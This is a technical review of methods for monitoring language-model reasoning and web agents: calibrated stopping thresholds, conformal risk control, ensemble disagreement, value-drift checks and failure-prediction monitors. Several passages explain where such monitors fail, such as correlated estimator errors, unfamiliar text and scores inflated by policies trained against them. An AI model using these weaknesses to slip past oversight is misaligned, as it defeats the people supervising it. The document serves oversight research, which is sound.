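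The ranking also has to hold across problems. A value model can be good at choosing among continuations of one problem and still be poor at deciding which of 1,000 problems to defer. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) addresses this when training a model to state its confidence after answering. The usual reward pushes each confidence score towards 1 if the answer was right and towards 0 if it was wrong. The paper's reward instead depends on whether the score falls on the correct side of a threshold computed from a pool of questions.

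With errors capped at 5%, the method raised the share of mathematics questions the model could answer from 0.8% to 42.4%. A separately trained classifier reached 33.6%, so the model didn't need to state its own confidence to get much of the improvement.

Calibration matters when the threshold represents a utility. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $w$, and the fallback is worth $r_\perp$. Continuing pays off only if $V - w(1 - V)$ is at least $r_\perp$, so the threshold on the value is

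$$\frac{r_\perp + w}{1 + w}.$$

If the fallback is worth 0.6 and a wrong answer carries a penalty of 4, the policy should stop whenever its chance of success falls below 0.92. If the estimates are too high, as raw PRM scores often are, the policy will continue many attempts it should stop. Davidov and colleagues found some miscalibration in their own estimates and acknowledge that it matters when the threshold represents a chance of success.

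### False alarms over a whole attempt

A rule that checks at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the value estimate for a sound attempt had a 2% chance of falling below the threshold at each of 20 independent checks, the rule would flag 33% of sound attempts. Successive estimates are correlated, so the real rate would be lower, but an overseer should still measure false alarms per attempt rather than per check.

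With exact values, repeated checking is less of a problem. If the rule stops attempts when the value falls below 0.5, fewer than half of the stopped attempts would have succeeded, however many checks there were. Learned estimates don't guarantee this even if they are calibrated at every position, because the first estimate to cross a threshold is often too low by chance.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, set the threshold using whole attempts instead. They collect graded attempts, keep the successful ones, and record the most suspicious score each one reached. They then choose a threshold that at most a share $\alpha$ of successful attempts should cross, with a margin for sampling error. An overseer needs at least 59 successful attempts to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

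This procedure works with any score. For their own, they use all the verifier scores so far, $s_1, \dots, s_t$, and estimate how much more likely the sequence is in a failed attempt than in a successful one:

$$M_t = \frac{p(s_1, \dots, s_t \mid \text{failure})}{p(s_1, \dots, s_t \mid \text{success})}.$$

The table gives results for an agent answering HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The target was a false-alarm rate of at most 40%.

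| Method | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Raw score, threshold from whole attempts | 12% | 36% |
| Likelihood ratio, threshold from whole attempts | 31% | 78% |

Recalibrating the raw scores did not reliably keep false alarms below the target either. A 40% false-alarm rate is too high for most human review, but the same procedure works with stricter targets.

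Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user could limit misses instead by swapping the roles of success and failure. The calibration set would then need at least 59 failed attempts for the same 5% limit, and collecting them is slow when failures are rare.

### Conformal risk control

*Conformal risk control* chooses a threshold that limits the rate of wrong answers without assuming that the scores are calibrated. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, November 2026) gives an example. The paper's score measures how improbable the model found the most surprising 10% of the tokens in its final answer, so a low score means high confidence. This is not a value estimate, but the method works with any score, including a value estimate with its direction reversed.

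Suppose the overseer has 300 graded cases and wants to release wrong answers in at most 6.5% of all cases. The method computes $301 \times 0.065 = 19.6$ and rounds down to 19. It then finds the 19th most confident wrong answer among the graded cases and releases only answers more confident than that one.

A new case does harm only if its answer is wrong and passes this cutoff. Its answer would then be among the 19 most confident wrong answers of all 301 cases. If the new case is equally likely to be any of the 301, this happens with probability at most $19/301$, or about 6.3%.

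That argument assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the graded cases and the new one would not change their joint probability. This holds if the cases are drawn at random from the same source and answered by the same policy. The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but the system will then withhold more right answers.

Chen and Li tested the method on Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, using an 8-billion-parameter model limited to about 4,000 tokens. It cut wrong answers from 30.3% to 5.8% of all problems, but also cut right answers from 29.3% to 16.7%. The limit on wrong answers holds on average over repeated draws of the calibration data, so individual tests can exceed it. The wrong-answer rate met its target in 28 of the 36 settings they tested.

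The limit also applies to the error rate across all cases, including those the system withholds. In this example, the system answered only 22.5% of the problems, and about 26% of those answers were wrong.

In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) distinguish the risk over all cases from the risk per released case. They recommend limiting the risk over all cases when there is a fixed budget for total harm, and the risk per released case when the goal is to release only low-risk cases. An overseer whose users will rely on each released answer usually needs to limit the risk per released case.

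Limiting the risk per released case takes more evidence. Chen and Li calculate that certifying an error rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence, when there are ten candidate thresholds, takes 44 accepted answers with no errors. Using their main score on Omni-MATH, they could certify only 3 of 72 combinations of model, token limit and target error rate, all with a target of 30%.

### When the policy or the problems change

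A new version of the policy or a harder set of problems can break exchangeability. When Chen and Li applied a threshold from one set of mathematics problems to Omni-MATH, their 4-billion-parameter model released every valid answer. Wrong answers reached 9.8% with the shorter token limit and 12.8% with the longer one, against a target of 6.5%. Kotte tested fixed thresholds on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers between datasets where the model's error rate was above the target.

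The simplest remedy is to grade a few hundred new cases and reset the threshold after every change to the policy. This is impractical when the policy changes every week. *Anytime-valid* methods instead keep a running tally of evidence, and their guarantee holds no matter when or how often the overseer checks it.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, designed such a method for specialist models that continue to learn after deployment. Their example is a hospital that allows errors in at most 5% of the answers its model releases. For each candidate threshold, the method starts with a tally of 1. Each answer that the threshold would release then multiplies the tally by

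$$1 - \lambda(e - \alpha),$$

where $e$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $\alpha$ is the error limit, and $\lambda$ is a stake chosen before the result is known. If the threshold's true error rate is at or above the limit, the tally can't grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, by a result known as Ville's inequality. A tally of 20 is therefore good evidence that the threshold is safe.

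With a 5% limit and the largest stake that Khosravi and Huo use, each right answer raises the tally by about 2.6% and each wrong one halves it. The tally reaches 20 after 116 right answers in a row, and one wrong answer cancels the gain from about 27 right ones. Their full method requires a higher tally because it tests 15 thresholds together.

The method doesn't assume exchangeability, but it assumes that a threshold stays roughly safe once certified. A sudden drop in the policy's quality could violate that assumption. In the paper's tests, it was the only one of ten methods that kept its error within the guaranteed limit and still released answers in every setting.

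It also requires checking every answer, including those the system withholds. An automatic verifier does this in their setting, but human reviewers usually check only some answers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies the common situation in which feedback arrives late and only for the cases sent to experts. Nobody then learns about the wrong answers that the monitor accepts. An overseer can address this by also sending reviewers a random sample of accepted cases.

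### Handing over to a stronger model or a person

An agent can hand over a single step and then continue by itself. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that used calendar, email, file and search tools. Before each action, a small classifier estimated the chance that the action was wrong, using signals such as the model's token probabilities and whether the command was well formed. The agent carried out low-risk actions, retried doubtful ones locally, and passed the riskiest to a 7-billion-parameter model. It required more confidence for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email.

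The classifier predicts whether the next action will fail, which is narrower than the value of the whole attempt. When the agent used these predictions to hand 30% of actions to the larger model, it completed 69% of 100 tasks, compared with 48% for the small model alone and 82% for the larger model alone. When it handed over a random 30% of actions, it completed 60%. The 9-point advantage over random choice has a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 18.8, so much of the improvement over the small model may come from using the larger model more often.

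The fallback must also be better than the original model on the cases it receives. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a small model with 92.7% accuracy deferred its least confident answers to a larger general model that was 87.5% accurate on the same task. Deferring 10% of the answers gave a combined accuracy of 93.4%, which is not clearly different from the small model's accuracy alone. Deferring 50% lowered the combined accuracy to 87.7%.

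There is little evidence on how well people handle cases that a model defers to them, and the most direct study covered here concerns medicine, not language model reasoning. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI model predicted whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For conditions where the study had marked the AI as unreliable, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when they saw the AI's mostly wrong predictions.

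Another group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those predictions. Their accuracy partly recovered, but they more often failed to treat conditions that needed treatment than clinicians working without AI did. The effect was strongest among those who had not used AI in their practice. Simulations of deferral usually assume that people decide as they would have without the AI, and this result contradicts that assumption.

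Other medical evidence is more encouraging. *MPD$^2$-Router* (2026), a paper on glaucoma screening, reports that an earlier system, CoDoC (2023), improved diagnostic accuracy and reduced workload by dividing cases between an AI model and clinicians.

An overseer who sets $r_\perp$ from reviewers' accuracy on ordinary cases will probably set it too high, because deferred cases tend to be harder and deferral can change how people decide. Grading reviewers on cases the monitor has deferred, under a realistic workload, would give a better estimate.

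## Disagreement between value estimates

Under a fixed threshold, every value estimate of 0.5 leads to the same decision, but an estimator can produce 0.5 for different reasons. Its training data may have contained many similar prefixes, about half of which ended well, in which case the uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome. Or it may have had no relevant data and produced a middling number by default, in which case the uncertainty is epistemic. A single estimate can't distinguish these cases, but the spread among several estimates of the same prefix might.

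### A known even chance and a guess

A Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, makes the difference exact. It has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which work roughly like counts of past successes and failures. With mean $\mu = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ and concentration $\kappa = \alpha+\beta$, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

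Beta(50, 50) and Beta(1, 1) both have a mean of 0.5. Beta(50, 50) has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the true value is almost certainly close to 0.5. Beta(1, 1) has a standard deviation of about 0.29 and makes every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

The beliefs Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) both give any one continuation an even chance of success, so a single outcome doesn't favor either belief. The outcomes of sixteen continuations can favor one, because the chance that all sixteen fail is 1 in 17 under Beta(1, 1) and about 1 in 23,000 under Beta(50, 50).

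The spread matters only if the overseer can check further before deciding, because the stopping rule from the previous section depends only on the mean. Suppose the fallback has an expected reward of 0.5. If the overseer could learn the true value before deciding, the expected reward would rise from 0.5 to about 0.52 under Beta(50, 50) and to 0.625 under Beta(1, 1). Fresh continuations or a reviewer's time are therefore much more useful in cases like Beta(1, 1).

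### Several heads on one network

The cheapest way to get a spread is to attach several output layers, called *heads*, to one network. Each head starts from different random weights and learns to predict the same labels. With $K$ heads and predictions $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the estimate and its uncertainty are the mean and standard deviation:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\bar r)^2}.$$

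Three heads that output 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 have a spread of 0.02. Heads that output 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 have the same mean and a spread of 0.40.

Researchers at ETH Zurich compared this design with three others in *RewardUQ* (2026). Their models predict which of two responses a person will prefer, so the results apply to value estimates only by analogy. They penalized each head for moving far from its random starting weights, to keep the heads from converging. They counted a prediction as confident if the two responses' score ranges (the mean plus or minus a multiple of the spread) did not overlap. An alarm based on disagreement would miss predictions that are confident but false.

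None of the four designs was best in every setting, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the method. Larger models gained less, which the researchers attribute to those models' overconfidence. They did not test any of the designs during reinforcement learning.

### Frozen random priors

Even with different starting weights, heads trained on the same data may agree on unfamiliar text for no good reason. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, counter this with a *frozen random prior*, a set of random outputs that training never changes. In simplified form, their value model computes

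$$V(s,\zeta) = \mu(s) + \sum_{m} \zeta_m\,\big[g_m(s) + p_m(s)\big],$$

where $s$ is the prefix, $\mu$ is the ordinary estimate, the $g_m$ are trainable outputs, the $p_m$ are the frozen ones and $\zeta$ is a list of random numbers. Each new draw of $\zeta$ gives another plausible value for the same prefix, and the variation between draws is the uncertainty.

Training reduces the squared gap between $V(s,\zeta)$ and the final grade $R$. If the entries of $\zeta$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average loss on a prefix is

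$$(\mu(s) - R)^2 + \sum_m \big[g_m(s)+p_m(s)\big]^2.$$

The second term disappears when each trainable output cancels its frozen partner. The network learns to do this on prefixes like those in the training data. On an unfamiliar prefix, the cancellation fails and the spread stays wide. On a familiar prefix that succeeds half the time, $\mu$ settles near 0.5 and the spread shrinks, so an overseer can distinguish an uncertain outcome from an unfamiliar prefix.

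### Learned beliefs

A network can also predict the width of its own belief. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, built BetaPRM, which outputs a mean $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$ for every step. Its training data records how many of 16 continuations succeeded from each prefix. An ordinary PRM learns to match that fraction. BetaPRM instead learns to make the observed count $K$ out of $N$ likely, where the likelihood is

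$$p(K \mid N,\alpha,\beta) = \binom{N}{K}\frac{B(K+\alpha,\;N-K+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

and $B$ is the Beta function. If 8 of 16 continuations succeed, Beta(50, 50) gave that count a probability of 18% and Beta(1, 1) gave it 6%. If none succeed, the figures are 0.004% and 6%. A narrow belief therefore pays off when it is right and costs a lot when it is wrong. A further penalty discourages high concentration where the mean is far from the observed fraction.

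When BetaPRM chose among 16 answers to mathematics problems with images, accuracy was on average 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with an ordinary PRM, depending on the base model. The two were about equally good at finding wrong steps, with BetaPRM's F1 scores between 0.6 points lower and 1.2 points higher. The wrong-step test used only the mean, so it provides no evidence about whether the concentration helps.

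Li and colleagues also tried replacing BetaPRM's learned uncertainty with $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ from an ordinary PRM, which depends only on the score $\mu$. In a method for allocating further attempts, this lowered accuracy on one benchmark from 26.0% to 22.4%. The learned concentration probably adds useful information, although the two versions also had different means, which may explain part of the drop. But BetaPRM's training does not force its predicted distribution to widen on unfamiliar text. The concentration comes from the same network as the mean and can be wrong where the mean is wrong.

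BayesianPRM, the method from Qiao and colleagues, combines heads and frozen priors with a learned weighting. A second network predicts each head's weight for a given prefix. It learns from held-out data to give more weight to heads whose predictions fit the observed counts. Because PRMs usually overestimate, a final adjustment favours lower scores by multiplying each head's weight by $e^{-r_m/\beta_2}$, where $r_m$ is the head's score. If two equally weighted heads output 0.9 and 0.3, the adjustment with $\beta_2 = 0.5$ lowers the combined score from 0.60 to about 0.44.

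Across four benchmarks of problems with images, BayesianPRM had an average expected calibration error of 0.186, compared with 0.257 for an ordinary PRM and 0.286 for BetaPRM. These figures concern each method's final score, not its spread. Overestimates made up 93% of the ordinary PRM's Brier score, so almost any downward shift would have helped. The weighting does seem to contribute, since removing it worsened calibration on the one benchmark where this was tested.

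### Why value-guided search stops helping

Much of the interest in these methods comes from a puzzle about value-guided search, which discards low-scoring solutions partway. Repeated sampling instead completes every solution. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) found that search did better than repeated sampling with few samples, but its lead shrank as the number of samples grew, until it fell behind. This held for two language models, for GSM8K and MATH, and for both value models and PRMs.

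They argue that the scorers rank paths wrongly, so search discards valid ones. In later work on uncertainty, Yu and colleagues trace these errors to reasoning paths unlike those in the training data. A larger search also finds more such paths. If 1% of wrong candidates get a mistakenly high score, the chance that at least one does is 15% among 16 wrong candidates and 47% among 64.

Their remedy, uncertainty-aware search, selects candidates using random draws from the value model instead of always keeping those with the highest mean scores, so it sometimes keeps a candidate with a low but uncertain score. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the samples. On GSM8K with 16 samples, coverage was 85.8% for ordinary value-guided search, 90.8% for repeated sampling and 90.5% for uncertainty-aware search.

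The remedy recovered nearly everything that search had lost, but it did no better than sampling without a value model. Some of the recovery may come from keeping a more varied set of candidates, which random selection would do even if the spread carried little information. These figures come from the February 2025 version of the paper, in which the method did not help on MATH. *Robust Search with Uncertainty-Aware Value Models for Language Model Reasoning*, mentioned earlier, is a later version.

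### Testing whether disagreement predicts errors

Better search and calibration are useful, but an alarm based on disagreement needs a spread that is wide when the estimate is wrong, and narrow often enough when it is right to avoid overwhelming reviewers with false alarms. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that predictions with low uncertainty can still be wrong. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* provides evidence that PRMs are, on average, more uncertain on unfamiliar reasoning. This is encouraging, but it doesn't give the error rates of an alarm.

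Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*. A 72-billion-parameter mathematics model judged whether each of 1,152 solution steps contained an error. For every step, it also wrote ten further critiques with more randomness, each ending in a verdict. The researchers averaged the verdict probabilities and used the entropy of the average, which is highest at 0.5, to predict whether the model's main verdict was wrong.

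The AUROC was 0.68, which is better than chance but far too low for a dependable filter. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped with equal spread, an alarm with a 10% false-alarm rate would catch about 27% of the wrong verdicts. The model's main verdicts were right 77% of the time, so among 1,000 verdicts the alarm would flag about 138, of which 61 would be wrong, and would miss another 165 wrong verdicts.

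Ye and colleagues also split the uncertainty into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} - \underbrace{\overline{H(p)}}_{\text{within critiques}} = \text{disagreement between critiques}.$$

Here $H(\bar p)$ is the entropy of the average probability, and $\overline{H(p)}$ is the average entropy of the individual probabilities. If two critiques both give 0.5, the total is 1 bit, all of it within the critiques. If one gives 0 and the other gives 1, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is disagreement. In the experiment, disagreement identified wrong verdicts nearly as well as the total did. But all the critiques came from one model, so a mistake it makes every time would cause no disagreement. The experiment also tested the correctness of steps, which differs from their value.

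The most discouraging result comes from *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search*, which trained a second model to predict when a PRM's scores were unreliable. That model did well on held-out data similar to its training data. It was then used to guide a search, which explored more branches where the model predicted unreliable scores. With ordinary instruction-tuned models, the guided search only matched standard search. With reasoning models it did worse, and increasingly so as it used more computation.

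The proposed explanation is that search produces text unlike the training data, which causes errors in both the uncertainty model and the process reward model (PRM). A monitor could fail in the same way. It may be accurate when an overseer tests it on ordinary trajectories but then fail to flag unusual ones.

A proper test for value estimates would measure Monte Carlo values at many prefixes on unfamiliar problems and check whether the spread between estimates is wide where they are wrong. None of the ensemble and learned-belief studies above reports that test with a false-alarm rate. The test would also need to compare the spread with the score alone, since estimates near 0.5 leave more room for spread than estimates near 0 or 1.

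### When estimators are wrong together

The main weakness of ensembles is that their members can share an error. Suppose $M$ estimators have errors that average zero, with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ between any two. The typical error of their average is $\sigma\sqrt{\rho+(1-\rho)/M}$, while the typical spread between them is $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For five estimators with $\sigma = 0.3$:

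| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average | Typical spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

As the estimators' errors become more correlated, their average becomes less accurate and their spread narrows, so the ensemble looks most certain when its error is largest. Adding estimators doesn't solve this, because at a correlation of 0.9 even an unlimited number would only lower the typical error from 0.29 to 0.28.

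Value heads that share a network are especially prone to making the same errors. If the network's hidden state is nearly the same for a flawed step and a sound one, every head receives nearly the same input for both. The frozen priors in BayesianPRM have the same problem because they also take that hidden state as input.

Shared training labels are a second cause. If the labels came from a stronger policy than the one being monitored, every ensemble member learns the overestimates described earlier, and their agreement gives no information about the mismatch between the two policies. BayesianPRM's shift towards lower scores can't fully correct this, because a weighted average of the heads' scores is never below the lowest score. If all the heads output 0.9 for a prefix with a true value of 0.3, the combined score is still 0.9. The danger grows when a policy is trained against the scores,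 because all the members' scores can then rise together.

### Comparing different language models

Models from different companies should share fewer errors than heads on one network. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the models' answers rather than value estimates, so their results are evidence about the general idea, not about ensembles of value models.

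The usual check for a single model is *self-consistency*, which means sampling several answers and seeing whether they match. It fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore measured how similar a model's answers were to each other ($S_{\text{self}}$) and to other models' answers ($S_{\text{cross}}$). The model's own inconsistency is $1 - S_{\text{self}}$, its disagreement with the others is $S_{\text{self}} - S_{\text{cross}}$, and the two add up to $1 - S_{\text{cross}}$. For example, a model that repeats one answer almost exactly ($S_{\text{self}} = 0.95$) looks safe because its inconsistency is only 0.05, but if the other models answer differently ($S_{\text{cross}} = 0.30$), the total is 0.70.

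Disagreement was most useful for these confident errors. Among the 5% of answers with the least inconsistency, wrong answers had clearly higher disagreement than right ones. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the combined measure raised the AUROC for spotting GPT-4o's errors from 0.59 to 0.70, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 0.53 to 0.58. By the earlier bell-curve calculation, an alarm that wrongly flags 10% of GPT-4o's correct answers would catch about 29% of its errors, up from 17%.

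The next table gives the average accuracy of the five open models when the system withholds the 20% of answers with the highest uncertainty. The combined measure used two samples from each of five models, and inconsistency used ten samples from one model, so each measure used ten samples in total.

| Questions | Inconsistency alone | Disagreement alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | 66.2% | 67.2% | 69.2% |
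| TriviaQA (trivia) | 69.0% | 61.8% | 70.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 75.0% | 75.0% | 73.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.8% | 54.0% | 54.2% |

On HotpotQA, the best case in the table, the combined measure would let through about 246 wrong answers per 1,000 questions instead of 270. On trivia, disagreement alone did much worse than inconsistency, so it is better used to supplement inconsistency than to replace it.

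The lack of improvement on GSM8K is the most relevant result here, because most work on value estimates concerns mathematics. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that disagreement helps most when correct answers are similar and wrong ones vary. Two solutions to a mathematics problem can differ a lot in wording and method, which raises the measured disagreement even when both are correct. Comparing only the final answers, or the value estimates that separate models give to one solution, would avoid this problem, but Hamidieh and colleagues tested neither.

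The TruthfulQA result may point to another limit. The benchmark's questions target misconceptions common in human writing, which models from different companies may all have learned. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that models with similar training data or designs can understate uncertainty. An overseer who builds a panel of value models should therefore measure how often they make the same mistakes, even if they come from different companies.

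## Detecting abnormal reasoning from changes in value

Besides comparing an ensemble's estimates of the same prefix, an overseer can follow one estimate from step to step and treat a sudden change as a warning. This change is the TD error. With no reward before the final grade, it is the new estimate minus the old one, except at the last step, where it is the grade minus the final estimate.

Outside language models, *DeepADMR* (2023) used the TD error to detect abnormal behaviour in networks of mobile devices in real time. A value network trained under normal conditions should predict each next value fairly well, so a large error suggests that the mobile network's state or reward is unusual compared with training.

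### The zero-drift check

If the values are exact, their changes average to zero. In the half-of-24 example from Davidov and colleagues, the possible rise from 0.83 to 0.95 balances the possible fall to 0.27 once each is weighted by its probability. An overseer can check this over many attempts without grading any answers. If the estimates drift steadily in one direction, the estimator is faulty, the policy has changed, or something is selecting text by its score. The table shows how each cause would look in the same example.

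| Situation | Estimate before | Chance of division sign | Average estimate after | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values, original policy | 0.83 | 82% | 0.83 | 0 |
| Estimator scores unfinished work too low | 0.60 | 82% | 0.83 | +0.23 |
| A more careless policy | 0.83 | 60% | 0.68 | −0.15 |
| Search keeps the higher-scoring of two samples | 0.83 | 97% | 0.93 | +0.10 |

The sample must include every attempt. Failed attempts all end at a value of zero, so an overseer who looked only at failures would see a downward drift even if the value estimates were exact.

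An estimator can pass this check and still be useless. One that always outputs 0.5 never drifts, and neither does a critic with value flattening. An estimator that is 0.2 too high at every step also passes until the attempts are graded. The size of the changes is a further check. With exact values, the squared changes over a whole attempt, including the last step, add up on average to $V_0(1-V_0)$, where $V_0$ is the starting value. From 0.83 that is 0.143, and the choice of operator accounts for 0.068 of it. With a flat critic, nearly all of the change comes at grading, while a noisy estimator's squared changes add up to more than $V_0(1-V_0)$.

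Averages can also hide errors that cancel, such as high estimates that tend to rise and low ones that tend to fall. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used a regression that would detect this pattern, though they applied it to the beliefs that language models express rather than to value estimates. GPT-4o scored the belief expressed at each reasoning step from 0 to 1, and the researchers then fitted

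$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b + \beta_0 + \varepsilon,$$

where $b$ is the current belief and $\Delta b$ is the next change. If nobody can predict the changes from the current belief, $\beta_1$ is zero. It was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt in which a single model reasoned step by step, so the models tended to grow more convinced of whatever they already leaned towards. On forecasting questions, scores further from zero went with less accurate predictions.

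The same regression would work on value estimates, but random noise pushes $\beta_1$ below zero, because an estimate that is too high by chance usually falls at the next step. A negative slope may therefore mean only that the estimator is noisy.

### What a sharp fall can mean

A sharp fall may come from a new mistake, like the multiplication sign in the half-of-24 example, or from the policy detecting an old one. Detecting a mistake usually raises the chance of success, and therefore the exact value, as when the model that Du and colleagues studied found its sign error. But a learned estimator that missed the mistake may lower its score only when the policy writes "wait, that's wrong". The value axis also drops just before a model backtracks. An overseer who stopped the policy at that point would interrupt a useful correction.

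Unfamiliar text can also cause a fall in estimated value, because the estimator's output on such text may be little better than a guess. Wide disagreement among several estimators would be some evidence for this explanation. If the policy is an agent, acting through tools or websites, the cause may be outside the policy, such as a page that fails to load.

The TD error can't distinguish these cases by itself. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) found that process reward models detect some reasoning anomalies but can't classify them, while language models given an explicit list of error types can. This suggests using a fall in value to choose which passages a more compute-intensive monitor should examine.

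### Combining level, change and persistence

A proposed rule would flag an attempt when the value estimate falls by at least 0.3 in one step, to below 0.5, and stays below 0.5 for two more steps. None of the studies discussed here tested this rule on value estimates.

- The sequence 0.83, 0.27, 0.30, 0.25 would trigger the alarm.
- The sequence 0.83, 0.27, 0.78, 0.80 would not, because the policy recovers.
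- The sequence 0.95, 0.62, 0.60, 0.61 would not, because success is still more likely than failure.

A slow decline from 0.83 to 0.30 in steps of 0.05 would also go undetected, so the overseer would still need a simple threshold on the value itself. Waiting two steps is risky if the agent's next action is to send an email or delete a file, so before such actions the alarm should respond to the fall immediately.

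The overseer could choose the 0.3 threshold from data. *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience* (2026) does this for another signal, the mismatch between an agent's uncertainty in its reasoning and the uncertainty in the evidence it has retrieved. The method measures the standard deviation of this mismatch on successful runs and flags any step where the mismatch exceeds a set multiple of that standard deviation. A slower monitor then diagnoses the flagged step.

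### Predicting failure in agents

*Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a change-based alarm. Its model scores each step of an agent that navigates websites. The model first writes a checklist of subgoals for the task, then estimates how far the agent has completed each one and averages the results. In one experiment, whenever the score fell below that of the previous step, the agent used the model's feedback to revise its action. The success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.9%, or from 39 to 46 of 165 tasks. The gain is small, and the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the trigger from that of the feedback.

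Web-Shepherd's scores give a practical example of drift. In a sample of 30 successful and 30 failed runs, the scores rose steadily in the successes and stayed fairly flat in the failures. Exact values would rise in successes and fall in failures, leaving the average unchanged. Any mixture of rising and flat curves rises on average, so these scores can't be exact values. One reason for the drift is that the scores measure progress, which accumulates. Another is that the agent in these runs chose the highest-scoring of several candidate actions. An alarm for scores that fail to rise would suit these failures better than an alarm for falling scores, which would miss many of them.

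In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) predicted failure from behaviour observable from outside the model. They collected 2,183 runs by agents built on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. From each prefix of a run, they computed 31 behavioural features, such as repeated actions, loops and errors. They also asked the agent ten times at each step what it intended to do, and computed 18 more features from inconsistencies in its answers. A logistic regression combined the features into a risk score.

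Their labels differ from the copied grades that most critics learn from. A failed run may begin with good steps, so another language model read each failed run and marked the *key step*, the first serious error that the agent never corrected. Only prefixes from that step onward counted as failing. On 150 runs that people also labelled, 80% of the model's key steps were within one step of the human choice.

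With a threshold of 0.5, monitors trained on final outcomes would have stopped 87% to 93% of successful runs early, compared with about 28% for monitors trained on key steps. Part of this drop occurs because key-step labels mark fewer prefixes as failing, which generally lowers the scores and makes the 0.5 threshold harder to reach. With these labels, the risk score also no longer estimates the chance of final failure. As a failed run continues, its label can change from good to failing but never back, so even a perfect score would drift upward on average, and the zero-drift check would raise a false warning.

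In one run, the agent had to set a due date in January 2030. At step 8 it clicked "Previous Month" instead of opening the list of years, and the risk score crossed the threshold. The agent then clicked the same few elements repeatedly and reached the 30-step limit without finishing. Stopping it at step 8 would have saved 22 steps.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small recurrent network, which carries a running summary from step to step, on runs from four agent benchmarks. The network estimates the chance that the run will fail within the next $H$ steps. If $H$ is infinite, this is one minus the value. A short horizon treats only the last few prefixes of a failed run as failing, which is a cruder way to handle the labelling problem than using key steps. *PrefixGuard* set its alarm threshold so that about 10% of successful runs should cross it.

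*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to check a team of agents' work after each step and either let it continue or raise an alarm. When it raises an alarm, the model identifies the decisive error and the agent responsible for it. The decisive error is the step whose correction would have turned failure into success. The training data included failures the researchers made by inserting an error into a sound run.

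| Monitor | False alarms on successful runs | Failures caught | What counts as caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Up to 10% | 31% to 32% | Alarm at or after the key step, before the run ends |
| Pan and colleagues | Up to 20% | 44% to 45% | Same |
| PrefixGuard | 10% (target) | 56% to 93% | Any alarm during the run |
| AgentForesight | 2.4% | 59.5% | Alarm names the exact step |

These figures are hard to compare because their definitions and test sets differ. Pan and colleagues chose the best threshold for each limit on the same runs they used to measure detection, which makes their figures slightly optimistic. AgentForesight's low false-alarm rate comes from unusually clean successful runs, because the researchers had removed runs with invalid tool calls or steps that strayed from the subgoal. Its external test used Who&When, which contains only failed runs, so the test couldn't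 measure false alarms. On that set, AgentForesight identified the right step 58% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4.1.

An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. Two simpler methods in the PrefixGuard study caught 81% to 100% of failures on three benchmarks, but mostly just before the runs ended, while PrefixGuard's alarms came clearly earlier. The researchers did not measure how well PrefixGuard works on new tasks or new agents, which an overseer would need to know after a model update.

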